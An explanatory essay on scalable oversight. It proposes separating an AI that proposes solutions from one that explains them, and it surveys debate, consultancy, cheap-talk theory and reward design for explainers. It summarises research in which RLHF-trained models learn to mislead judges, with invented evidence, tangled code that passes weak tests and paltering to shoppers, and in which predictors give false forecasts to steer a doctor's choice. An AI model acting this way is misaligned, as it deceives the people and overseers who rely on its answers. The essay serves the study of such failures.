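# Separating the AI that proposes solutions from the AI that explains them

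## Why one AI that proposes and explains learns to persuade, and the proposal to split it

An AI system that answers a hard question usually both produces a solution and argues for it to the judge, the person who decides whether to use it. Some AI safety researchers have proposed dividing these jobs between two systems, a proposer that produces a candidate solution and an explainer that helps the judge assess it. In many experiments, a weaker AI model plays the judge. The split matters most when the judge cannot check the solution directly, as with a long program or an unfamiliar medical question, and must rely on the explanation.

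The argument for the split starts from how developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text, and further training shapes its answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. This process rewards truth only as far as the raters and the reward model can recognise it, which becomes a problem once the system knows more than its raters do. Researchers call the task of supervising such a system scalable oversight.

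Two set-ups from that field recur throughout the subject. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner. The hope is that each side will expose the other's false or misleading claims. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises Irving and colleagues' theoretical result that, if both sides play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

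The other set-up is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and experimenters typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

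### The incentive argument

If a single system chooses both a solution *s* and an explanation *e*, and earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise, training pushes it towards the pair with the highest P(accept | *s*, *e*). The judge would like it to pick the solution with the highest P(correct | *s*), which doesn't depend on the explanation.

Suppose the system has two candidate solutions. Solution A has a 90% chance of being right, but it is awkward to explain, and the judge accepts even the most persuasive explanation of it only 60% of the time. Solution B has a 50% chance of being right, and the judge accepts its most persuasive explanation 85% of the time. A system rewarded for acceptance therefore offers B, even though A is more likely to be right.

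How much harm this does depends on how well the judge can tell right from wrong after hearing the pitch. If the judge cannot tell at all, a system that offers A gets a wrong solution accepted in 6% of cases (0.6 × 0.1), and one that offers B does so in 42.5% (0.85 × 0.5). That assumption is pessimistic, but there is some evidence for it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested "open consultancy", where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as a deployed assistant does. The AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

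A sufficiently accurate judge would give the system an incentive to propose A instead of B. If the judge always accepts B when B is right, those cases account for 50 of the 85 points. The other 35 come from the half of cases in which B is wrong, so the judge is accepting 70% of the wrong versions. For the system to switch to A, acceptance of B has to fall below 60%, which means the judge must accept fewer than 20% of the wrong versions. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is called the false positive rate, and it is the most important number in the experiments below.

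The system can learn to persuade without intending to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepted, so over many rounds the system drifts towards solutions that are easy to argue for. A better model of the judge would not solve this. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* recalls a thought experiment in which an optimiser has a perfect model of a human evaluator. The option rated highest may still be terrible, because the human cannot evaluate options perfectly. This is a severe case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimise for it.

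Consultancy experiments show how persuasion affects judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, several studies have found that human and AI judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and when the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF supervision. In that study, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% after a single expert argued for one answer, which was not a statistically significant change.

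The consultant in these experiments has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which is a harsher test than a model that mostly argues for answers it rates as correct. The results show that a judge facing one advocate is easy to lead, but they don't show whether training teaches models to lead the judge.

### What happens when approval is the reward

In the best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF, with no deliberate push towards deception, makes models better at convincing people without making them better at the task. They separated three rewards: actual correctness, the verdict of a human with limited time, and the automatic proxy for that verdict used in training. They worried that training would raise the second and third but not the first.

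One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, against two reward models. One was built from human judgements of arguments on this task, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. All were paid more for correct verdicts.

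| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The judges kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds).

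Training made the model's bad arguments more convincing. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the inventions were sometimes plainly irrelevant, and an argument might start out defending one answer and finish defending the other. After training, the made-up statistics looked authoritative, the arguments stayed consistent, and the fallacies were harder to spot. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

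This is weaker evidence than it first appeared, though many later papers cite it as a natural example of a model learning to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that in the question task the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each story, too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of examples. The reward model was not given the story at all. Since the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound right.

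Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer model and giving both sides the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but restored the truncation, although accuracy then stayed near chance. By that definition, rising reward with flat accuracy would not count as a failure. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found milder truncation, affecting about a third of the prompts, and left open how much it explains. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

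Chandna and colleagues agree that the incentive clearly exists in theory and say that it has already shown up in production systems trained on user feedback. The disagreement is about how often it takes effect in ordinary training. Their results suggest that when a model can learn the truth and the reward reflects it, telling the truth is often the easier way to win approval. This is somewhat reassuring for tasks people can check, but less so for scalable oversight, where the judge normally lacks the information to recognise a correct answer. In that setting, though, the model would usually know more than the judge, unlike in the truncated experiment.

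Later experiments come closer to that situation. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues built a simulated shop in which the assistant can see a table of product features and the customer cannot. They trained small Llama models on ratings that a larger model, playing the customer, gave straight after the conversation. Satisfaction climbed during training while real utility fell, eventually below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. For comparison they trained a second version on ratings that came after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people tried the two:

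| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most because it shows that people could not tell the two assistants apart at the point when an ordinary rating scheme would collect their scores.

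*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined what the assistant claimed. It used models from the same shop experiments, so it is not an independent replication. When the product data did not show whether an item had the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the item lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own estimates of the truth, which the researchers measured from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, shifted much less than its claims, so it had not become confused about the products. The most damaging habit after training was paltering, which means saying things that are literally true in order to mislead, and the harm it did to customers nearly doubled.

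Others have found the effect with different audiences:

- Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to catch in spot checks.
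- El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, mostly from a low base: misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches went from 0.91% to 1.43%. In the tenth, one model's disinformation on social media fell. Real people shown pairs of pitches preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

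In a well-known case from a deployed model, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives the example of the model responding with admiration to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

The main counter-evidence also concerns sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks in three open models, using copies that the developers had released after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was there before any training on human preferences began. The preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues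 (2026) examined the preferences themselves. In three large datasets, the response that people preferred was more likely to be the more validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that margin came from cases in which agreeing with the user was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while in a dataset with more varied annotators the margin was slightly negative.

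This evidence undercuts the common story that human raters make chatbots flatter people, but it only partly weakens the incentive argument. The shop experiments measured how a model sells its own solution, which is different behaviour from agreeing with a user's opinion. In the preference stage that Yang and colleagues studied, the model also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the incentive argument is about a system that keeps searching for whatever a judge will accept. When training rewards acceptance directly and the judge cannot see the facts, the experiments mostly match the argument's predictions, at least in small models and simulated settings. Still, if a good part of the tendency to please comes from the text that models learn from at the start, changing the reward will not remove that part.

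AI systems already have persuasive skill that training could reward. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed people's political attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

### The 2020 proposal: an option generator and an epistemic helper

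In July 2020, a researcher writing as Nandi posted *Splitting Debate up into Two Subsystems* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post starts from debate as a way of learning what people value. Two debaters each propose and defend a solution to a value-laden problem, a human picks one, and the choice is used to train a model that predicts human preferences. This is useful where people cannot simply state or demonstrate what they want.

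Nandi objects that a debater still earns its reward by convincing the judge. Cross-examination by an opponent makes misleading arguments riskier, which in the example above means lowering acceptance of B until A earns more reward. The post compares this to putting on a bandaid instead of preventing the wound. In practice, a debater looks for the solution that it can most easily convince the human of. It merges two steps that are separate in theory, working out what the human would value most and then arguing for it.

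Since proposing and helping people reason are different functions, Nandi suggests training a different agent for each.

The **option generator** proposes solutions by predicting what the human would propose or pick for a given problem. It learns from a human's answers to many questions about values. It should not interact with the human whose values it is predicting, and ideally it has no way to influence those values.

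The **epistemic helper** is the explainer. It helps people deliberate about the options it receives, so that they can assess solutions they could not have assessed alone. Its reward should depend on how much it helped them reason.

People will not always need both the generator and the helper. The generator is enough when they can recognise a good solution but cannot come up with one. In other cases, the helper might teach them enough about a problem that they find good solutions themselves. But Nandi notes that people who have learned about a problem may still lack the creativity to propose good solutions, and would then need the generator too.

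The version of the helper closest to debate keeps two debaters, but each defends an option from the generator, and the judge scores them on how illuminating they were instead of on which option won. The post illustrates this with a choice between a holiday in Bali and one in Alaska. The traveller has no passport for Bali but could get one quickly. In a standard debate, the advocate for Bali keeps quiet about the passport because mentioning it would give the other side an objection. But the traveller would want to know that they need a passport and that an expedited one is available, so a debater scored on insight has a reason to mention it.

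Nandi immediately points out that an agent rewarded when the judge calls it insightful will, left to itself, learn to make the judge feel helped. This repeats the original problem, with the feeling of being helped in place of conviction. The post suggests some helpers that are very different from debaters: one that guides introspection as a therapist might, one that teaches, and one that draws diagrams of the relevant probabilities or of how events might unfold. It also lists some candidate rewards, most of which test whether the human has become more capable. But Nandi says the post has no good proposal for how to build the helper, and points readers to market making, a more refined version of the idea by someone else.

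The post's contribution is the division of labour. Nandi explains the reason for it most clearly in a reply to a commenter who asked whether the helper would be just as useful alone. The agent that learns to produce solutions people approve of should not also explain why they should approve, because then "it would have an incentive to convince us".

In the earlier example, suppose an explainer with no stake in the verdict describes both solutions, and the judge then accepts A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. (These figures are invented, but their direction is what one would expect if the explanation is informative.) Even a proposer that optimizes only for acceptance now does better by offering A, which is the intended effect of the split. Because the proposer no longer writes the pitch, a solution's chance of acceptance depends much more on its merits. This works only if the explainer's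 reward doesn't reintroduce a stake in the verdict and the proposer doesn't find solutions that are persuasive without a pitch.

The post raises another worry, which would remain even if the explainer were perfectly neutral. An advocate at least gives the judge a recommendation, but a helper rewarded for surfacing considerations may keep adding more, leaving the person well informed about Bali and Alaska but still undecided between them.

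## What to reward the explainer for

A separate explainer still has to learn from some reward, and the wrong reward would again give it a stake in the verdict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard economic model of how a stake affects advice. In the model, an adviser knows something that the listener doesn't and sends a message about it, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on either party's payoff, and the listener cannot verify it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

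### What a stake does to advice

In the simplest version, the adviser sees a number ω that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action *a* equal to ω, and loses (*a* − ω)². The adviser wants the action to be ω + *b*, and loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², where *b* is the adviser's bias. A builder who wants every client to spend slightly more than the job is worth has a small positive *b*.

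An adviser with any positive bias cannot credibly report the exact number. If the listener believed such reports, the adviser would add *b* to each one. A listener who expected this would subtract *b*, and the adviser would then gain by adding more. Only vague reports are stable. The adviser says which of several intervals contains ω, and the listener chooses the midpoint of that interval.

The adviser will name the right interval every time only if, when ω is on the border between two intervals, the adviser is indifferent between their midpoints. ω + *b* must then lie halfway between the midpoints, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. Because the lengths add up to 1, the shortest of *N* intervals has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*. This length must be positive, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1, which limits the number of distinct messages.

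| Bias *b* | Most messages the adviser can convey | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit (full disclosure) | – |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0–0.26, 0.26–1 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0–1 |

At a bias of 0.05, the listener's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 for a listener who gets no advice. A listener who simply trusted the adviser would be off by only 0.05, because the adviser would inflate each report by that amount. When the bias is small, then, most of the error comes from the listener's reasonable suspicion. Trust leads to a larger error than suspicion only when the bias is large.

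An explainer rewarded for acceptance is an extreme case of an adviser with a stake in the verdict, because it gains from acceptance whether the solution is good or bad. If some message reliably led to acceptance, the explainer would send it every time, and a judge who understood this would learn nothing from it. Real explanations are not pure cheap talk, though, because a judge can check some of their content, such as a proof step or a quotation. That content gives the judge some information even when the explainer has a stake.

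The model also assumes that the listener knows the size of the adviser's bias and draws the correct inference from each message. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), says that the listener in equilibrium "knows" the adviser's strategy. Few people who read an AI system's explanation know what the system's training rewarded. *Naive Audience and Communication Bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) relaxes the assumption by allowing the listener to be unaware of the adviser's incentives and to believe that every report is truthful. The outcome then changes drastically, and the adviser's language becomes inflated.

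Language models don't behave like the adviser in the theory, at least when their stake comes only from a prompt. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, rather than the vague intervals the theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty.

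This exaggeration doesn't help the adviser when the listener knows the bias and subtracts it, but it would mislead a listener who doesn't. Some of the models could use the vaguer strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the theory allows, the reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other models did so in at most 0.5%. The results are mildly encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a model trained for many rounds with rewards determined by the listener's action.

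### Asking the judge

The easiest reward to collect is a rating of how helpful the judge found the explanation. This rating measures the judge's impression right after the explanation, and, as the 2020 post conceded, an explainer can improve that impression without improving the explanation. Confidence and simplicity feel helpful, so an explainer that learns from these ratings has a reason to leave out complications that would make its explanation seem less helpful. In the simulated shop, ratings taken right after the conversation barely distinguished the honest assistant from the misleading one.

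A more demanding question for the judge is how much the information improved the decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, define this precisely. Let *x*₀ be the choice the judge would have made beforehand and *x*₁ the choice the judge makes after reading the information. The judge estimates the payoff *U* of both choices in the light of the new information, and the information is worth the difference, less any price paid for it:

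value = E[*U*(*x*₁) | information] − E[*U*(*x*₀) | information]

The explainer gets no reward for information that changes no decision, however pleasant it is to read. The judge sees the information before valuing it, as a human rater does in RLHF, but can base the estimate only on what the explainer chose to reveal.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show the consequence with a forecasting problem. The probabilities here are theirs, but the story is invented. A judge forecasting whether a supplier will go bankrupt this year starts at 10%. The explainer knows that the supplier has missed a loan payment, which by itself would raise the forecast to 40%. It also knows that the bank has since extended the loan, which brings the forecast down to 20%.

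The judge's payoff is the log score, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to whatever then happened. Someone who hears only about the missed payment now believes in a 40% chance of bankruptcy. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives this judge's estimate of what the news was worth:

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31

The same calculation for a judge who hears both facts uses 0.2 in place of 0.4 and 0.8 in place of 0.6, and comes to only 0.04. But given everything the explainer knows, the chance of bankruptcy is 20%. At that probability, moving the judge from 10% to 40% does harm:

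| What the explainer reveals | Judge's forecast | Value by the judge's own estimate | Expected value at the true probability of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payment only | 40% | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| The missed payment and the extension | 20% | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The explainer gets seven times as much reward for not mentioning the extension, and the judge ends up with a worse forecast than if they had heard nothing. This happens even though the explainer says nothing false and has no stake in whether the judge predicts bankruptcy, and the judge reasons flawlessly from the information.

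The reason is that, under the log score, the judge's estimate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is never negative, so a judge who estimates value this way never concludes that the information did harm. The explainer's reward depends on how far it moves the judge's opinion, and a half-truth often moves it further than the whole truth.

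A suspicious judge could sometimes recover the missing fact. In the example, if the bank had refused an extension, the forecast would have risen to 50%, and the explainer would have earned even more by saying so (about 0.51). Its silence about the bank suggests that the extension went through. But the judge can only infer this if it knows that there was something to ask about the bank and that the explainer had the answer. People who need an explainer often don't know such things. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer their own remedy, a marginal-value mechanism that revalues each piece of information after later contributors have responded to it. They present it as a generalisation of market making.

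### Scoring the judge's forecasts

Where a question eventually has a known answer, there is a simpler remedy, which is to wait for the answer and reward the explainer for how much it improved the judge's score. The log score is a proper scoring rule. If an event has probability *p* and the judge forecasts *x*, the expected score is

*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)

which is highest when *x* equals *p*. An explainer that knows *p* therefore does best by bringing the judge to exactly that forecast. In the bankruptcy example, it expects to lose 0.05 by mentioning only the missed payment and to gain 0.04 by mentioning both facts, so withholding the extension no longer pays.

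That advantage holds only on average. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the explainer that hid the extension earns 1.39, while one that revealed everything earns 0.69. The average gap between the two policies reaches twice its standard error only after about 70 questions like this one. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, and some questions never resolve. Still, the simulated shop suggests that outcomes are worth waiting for, although the assistant there learned from satisfaction ratings instead of a proper scoring rule.

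The 2020 post suggested testing how well people predict events, either in the real world or in simulations. It also considered personal questions, such as how happy someone will be with a choice. Predictions about one's own happiness might be self-fulfilling, however. A traveller who expects to love Alaska, for example, may enjoy it more as a result. The post therefore suggested having people predict how happy others would say they were.

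A commenter on the post raised the general objection to rewarding forecast accuracy. An explainer that gains when the judge forecasts well can also gain by changing which events the judge forecasts, or how those events turn out. An honest forecast of a coin flip has an expected log score of −0.69, while an honest forecast of an event with a 99% chance has an expected score of −0.06. Rewarding the raw score would therefore encourage the explainer to steer the judge towards easy questions and to make the world more predictable.

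Rewarding the explainer only for improving on the judge's starting forecast gives it less reason to choose easy questions, because a judge who is already right has little to gain. However, it also gives the explainer a reason to choose questions on which the judge starts out badly wrong, and an explainer that meets the same judge repeatedly could earn more reward by leaving some misconceptions in place to correct later. Developers can avoid much of this by fixing the list of questions in advance, but they would still need another answer to the worry about outcomes.

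### When a forecast influences the outcome

A predictor can influence outcomes whenever someone uses its forecast to make a decision, even if it isn't extremely powerful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an example in which a decision maker chooses between two actions and wants the one more likely to succeed. Suppose a doctor is choosing between treatment A, which works half the time, and treatment B, which works a quarter of the time. A predictor gives the chance of success for each, and earns the log score on whichever treatment the doctor then uses.

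If the predictor is honest, the doctor picks A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports that A works only 20% of the time and is honest about B, the doctor picks B and its expected score rises to −0.56, because an outcome with a one-in-four chance is easier to forecast than one with an even chance. The lie halves the patient's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because the doctor never tries A.

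This matters for separating the two AIs because a judge choosing between two solutions is in the same position as the doctor. If the explainer's reward depends on forecasts about the chosen solution, the explainer again has a stake in the choice, because it benefits when the judge picks the solution whose result is easier to predict.

A hospital example in the same paper shows how much harm this can do. An intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be accurate for these patients. A forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care.

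Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. The predictor does best by giving an honest 90% for patients without extra care and falsely claiming a higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the predictor expects a score of −0.33. If both forecasts were honest, the unit would give the care and the predictor would expect −0.50. As Hudson explains, earlier work proved that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that is neutral between outcomes can guarantee that the decision maker always chooses the best action.

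The commenter on the 2020 post thought that explainers would be dangerous if they were agents. By the commenter's definition, an agent either plans ahead and picks actions for their predicted consequences, or was trained on an objective that depends on the consequences of its actions. A non-agent might learn only from historical questions, whose answers its words cannot affect. This is a sensible precaution, but developers can apply it only in part. They can prevent the explainer's words from affecting the outcome, but the explainer's purpose is to affect the judge, and a reward for the judge's improvement depends on that effect.

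Training on historical data may not be enough either. Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to influence outcomes. For example, it could learn to search for high-scoring predictions, or carry habits from historical data into settings where its predictions have effects.

The post's author agreed with the objection in principle but replied that it depends on how powerful the explainer is. Making the world more predictable may be much harder than helping a person predict it, so even an agent might be safe in the short term. That is plausible for attempts to reshape the world, but less convincing for decisions like the doctor's, where the predictor needs only one false number.

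Hudson proposes a different solution, which is to use two or more predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. With two predictors, the reward is

predictor 1's reward = score of predictor 1 − score of predictor 2

and the reverse for predictor 2. A more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from steering the doctor towards it. For each treatment, the doctor considers only the most favourable forecast, and then picks the treatment that looks best. If one predictor claims 20% for treatment A and its rival honestly says 50%, the doctor still uses A. The liar expects to score −0.92 against its rival's −0.69 and loses by 0.22. Exaggerating in the other direction fails too, because the doctor would try the oversold treatment and the honest rival would win.

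Hudson proves that with this arrangement the decision maker always takes the best action in equilibrium, and that among neutral scoring rules only this zero-sum kind can achieve this. Incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to appear by accident. But the incentive is weaker for treatments the doctor doesn't choose, because a predictor gains nothing by lying about them but may lose nothing either.

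Hudson also ran experiments in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward the models for influencing the decision. Without a countermeasure, the models became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and the version with two slightly different predictions did this faster than training that only stopped rewarding influence.

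The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which is rarely the case. The method also scores numbers, whereas an explainer produces prose that changes a judge's forecast. To apply it, one would need to separate the effects of two explanations, perhaps by showing each to a separate copy of an AI judge. This would bring back an opponent, as in debate, but the two explainers would compete to make the judge accurate rather than to win the verdict.

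Other solutions have drawbacks. Hudson notes that a decision maker who gives every action some chance of being chosen can elicit honest forecasts about all of them, but few doctors would agree to pick a terrible treatment at random. Another approach lets the expert choose the action and share in the resulting benefit, but the decision maker must then specify what counts as a benefit, which is often the hard part.

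### When forecasters will give their reasons

An explainer with every incentive to lead the judge to the right number may still have no incentive to explain anything. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for a series of experts who advise a supervisor.

They start from the idea that reasons help people avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a supervisor starts at 50% and two experts each arrive separately at 70%. If both read the same report, the supervisor should settle on 70%. If they relied on independent evidence, their opinions reinforce each other and the supervisor should settle on about 84%. The supervisor needs the experts' reasons, not just their numbers, to tell which case applies. In the mathematical model, reasons help whenever the experts' information partly overlaps. They add nothing when it is entirely separate or entirely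 shared, because the supervisor then knows how to combine the numbers.

The experts arrive one at a time and see all the earlier reports. Each gives the supervisor a probability and, if they choose, a written rationale, which takes effort. After each report, the supervisor announces an updated forecast. Once the outcome is known, each expert's payment depends on how much the supervisor's log score improved after that expert's report, and the supervisor's payment depends on the accuracy of every forecast.

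Srinivasan and colleagues prove that experts give no reasons under these rules. A supervisor who believes an expert is truthful adopts the expert's number with or without a rationale. Writing a rationale takes effort and doesn't change the payment, so an expert is better off skipping it, even though everyone's forecasts would be better if all the experts explained themselves.

The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any report without reasons. An expert who gives no reasons then has no influence and earns nothing. If the payment is large enough to cover the effort of writing, there is an equilibrium in which every expert reports an honest forecast and an honest rationale. Keeping the commitment may be difficult, because a supervisor who receives a believable forecast without reasons would score better by using it. An AI supervisor could make this easier, since developers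 can build the rule in and don't need to pay the system.

The guarantee is also weaker for the reasons than for the forecasts. An expert strictly loses by misreporting the forecast, but any rationale that supports the same number earns the same payment, even if it is false. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also giving each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores, which false reasons would reduce by misleading the experts who come afterwards. They sketch a version for questions with no known answer, in which the process stops at random and the supervisor's final opinion is used in place of the truth. All of this is theory that has not yet been tested in experiments, and it assumes ideal reasoners who care only about their payments.

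The result exposes a gap in forecast-based rewards for an AI explainer, because a judge who copies the explainer's number can get the same score as one who understands the problem. If the judge simply defers, the reward can elicit only an honest forecast, and the accompanying explanation could add nothing. That may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but a judge who has to decide whether a proposer's solution is sound needs valid reasons.

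### Testing what the judge has learned

One way to distinguish understanding from deference is to take the explainer away and give the judge new problems, so that there is no answer to copy. The 2020 post suggested testing whether people become better at finding solutions, and pointed out that a solution can be hard to find but easy to check. The tester can then check people's solutions without having to evaluate the explanation.

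The obvious way for the explainer to game this reward is to teach to the test. If it can anticipate the problems, it can pass on their answers or a trick that works only for them. Testing on problems the explainer has never seen makes this harder, though a narrow trick may still work for a whole class of them. A deeper limitation is that graders can mark only problems with checkable solutions, while the judge most needs help with solutions that nobody can easily check. The reward therefore relies on the explainer teaching the same way in both settings.

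Human tests are also slow. Reinforcement learning can require scores for more than a hundred thousand explanations, which is too many to test on people but not on a student model. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), at the Japanese company Sakana AI, used a student model in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. They wanted better training data for reasoning models, not help for human judges, but their design separates explaining from solving very cleanly.

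The teacher model receives both the problem and its correct solution, and only has to write an explanation that connects them. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the researchers measure how much probability it gives to the correct solution. The reward has two parts:

reward = student's log probability of the solution − λ × implausibility of the explanation

where λ sets the weight of the second part. Without it, the teacher could score well by simply repeating the solution in the explanation. The student would then predict the solution perfectly and learn nothing about how to find it. The second part compares the probabilities that the teacher, which has seen the solution, and the student, which has seen only the problem, would give to each next word of the explanation. (More exactly, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.) A step that makes sense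 only to someone who already knows the answer lowers the reward.

If the reward used only averages, a teacher could also exploit it by hiding one incomprehensible leap among many easy steps. Cetin and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the least likely part of the solution and the least natural step of the explanation.

The teacher had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set a model's behaviour. The researchers compared it with a pipeline that used cleaned-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion. They trained students on one set of explanations or the other, and then tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions:

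| Student and number of training examples | Average score before | After DeepSeek-R1 explanations | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

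The small teacher did better in every row, including with students more than four times its size. To check that the reward tracked learning, Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem, sorted them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The ranking correlated with the students' later performance at above 0.89. The teacher also helped students with a type of puzzle it had not been trained on, in which the student combines given numbers to reach a target. Students learned more from its explanations than from direct reinforcement learning on the puzzle.

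The researchers also trained a teacher of the same size in the usual way, by rewarding it for correct answers. Students trained on its raw explanations and then with reinforcement learning averaged 38.60, slightly below the 39.17 of a student with no extra training. Students of the teacher trained to explain reached 50.53 after the same reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because only the teacher trained to explain was given the correct solutions, but it suggests that a good solver is not automatically a good explainer.

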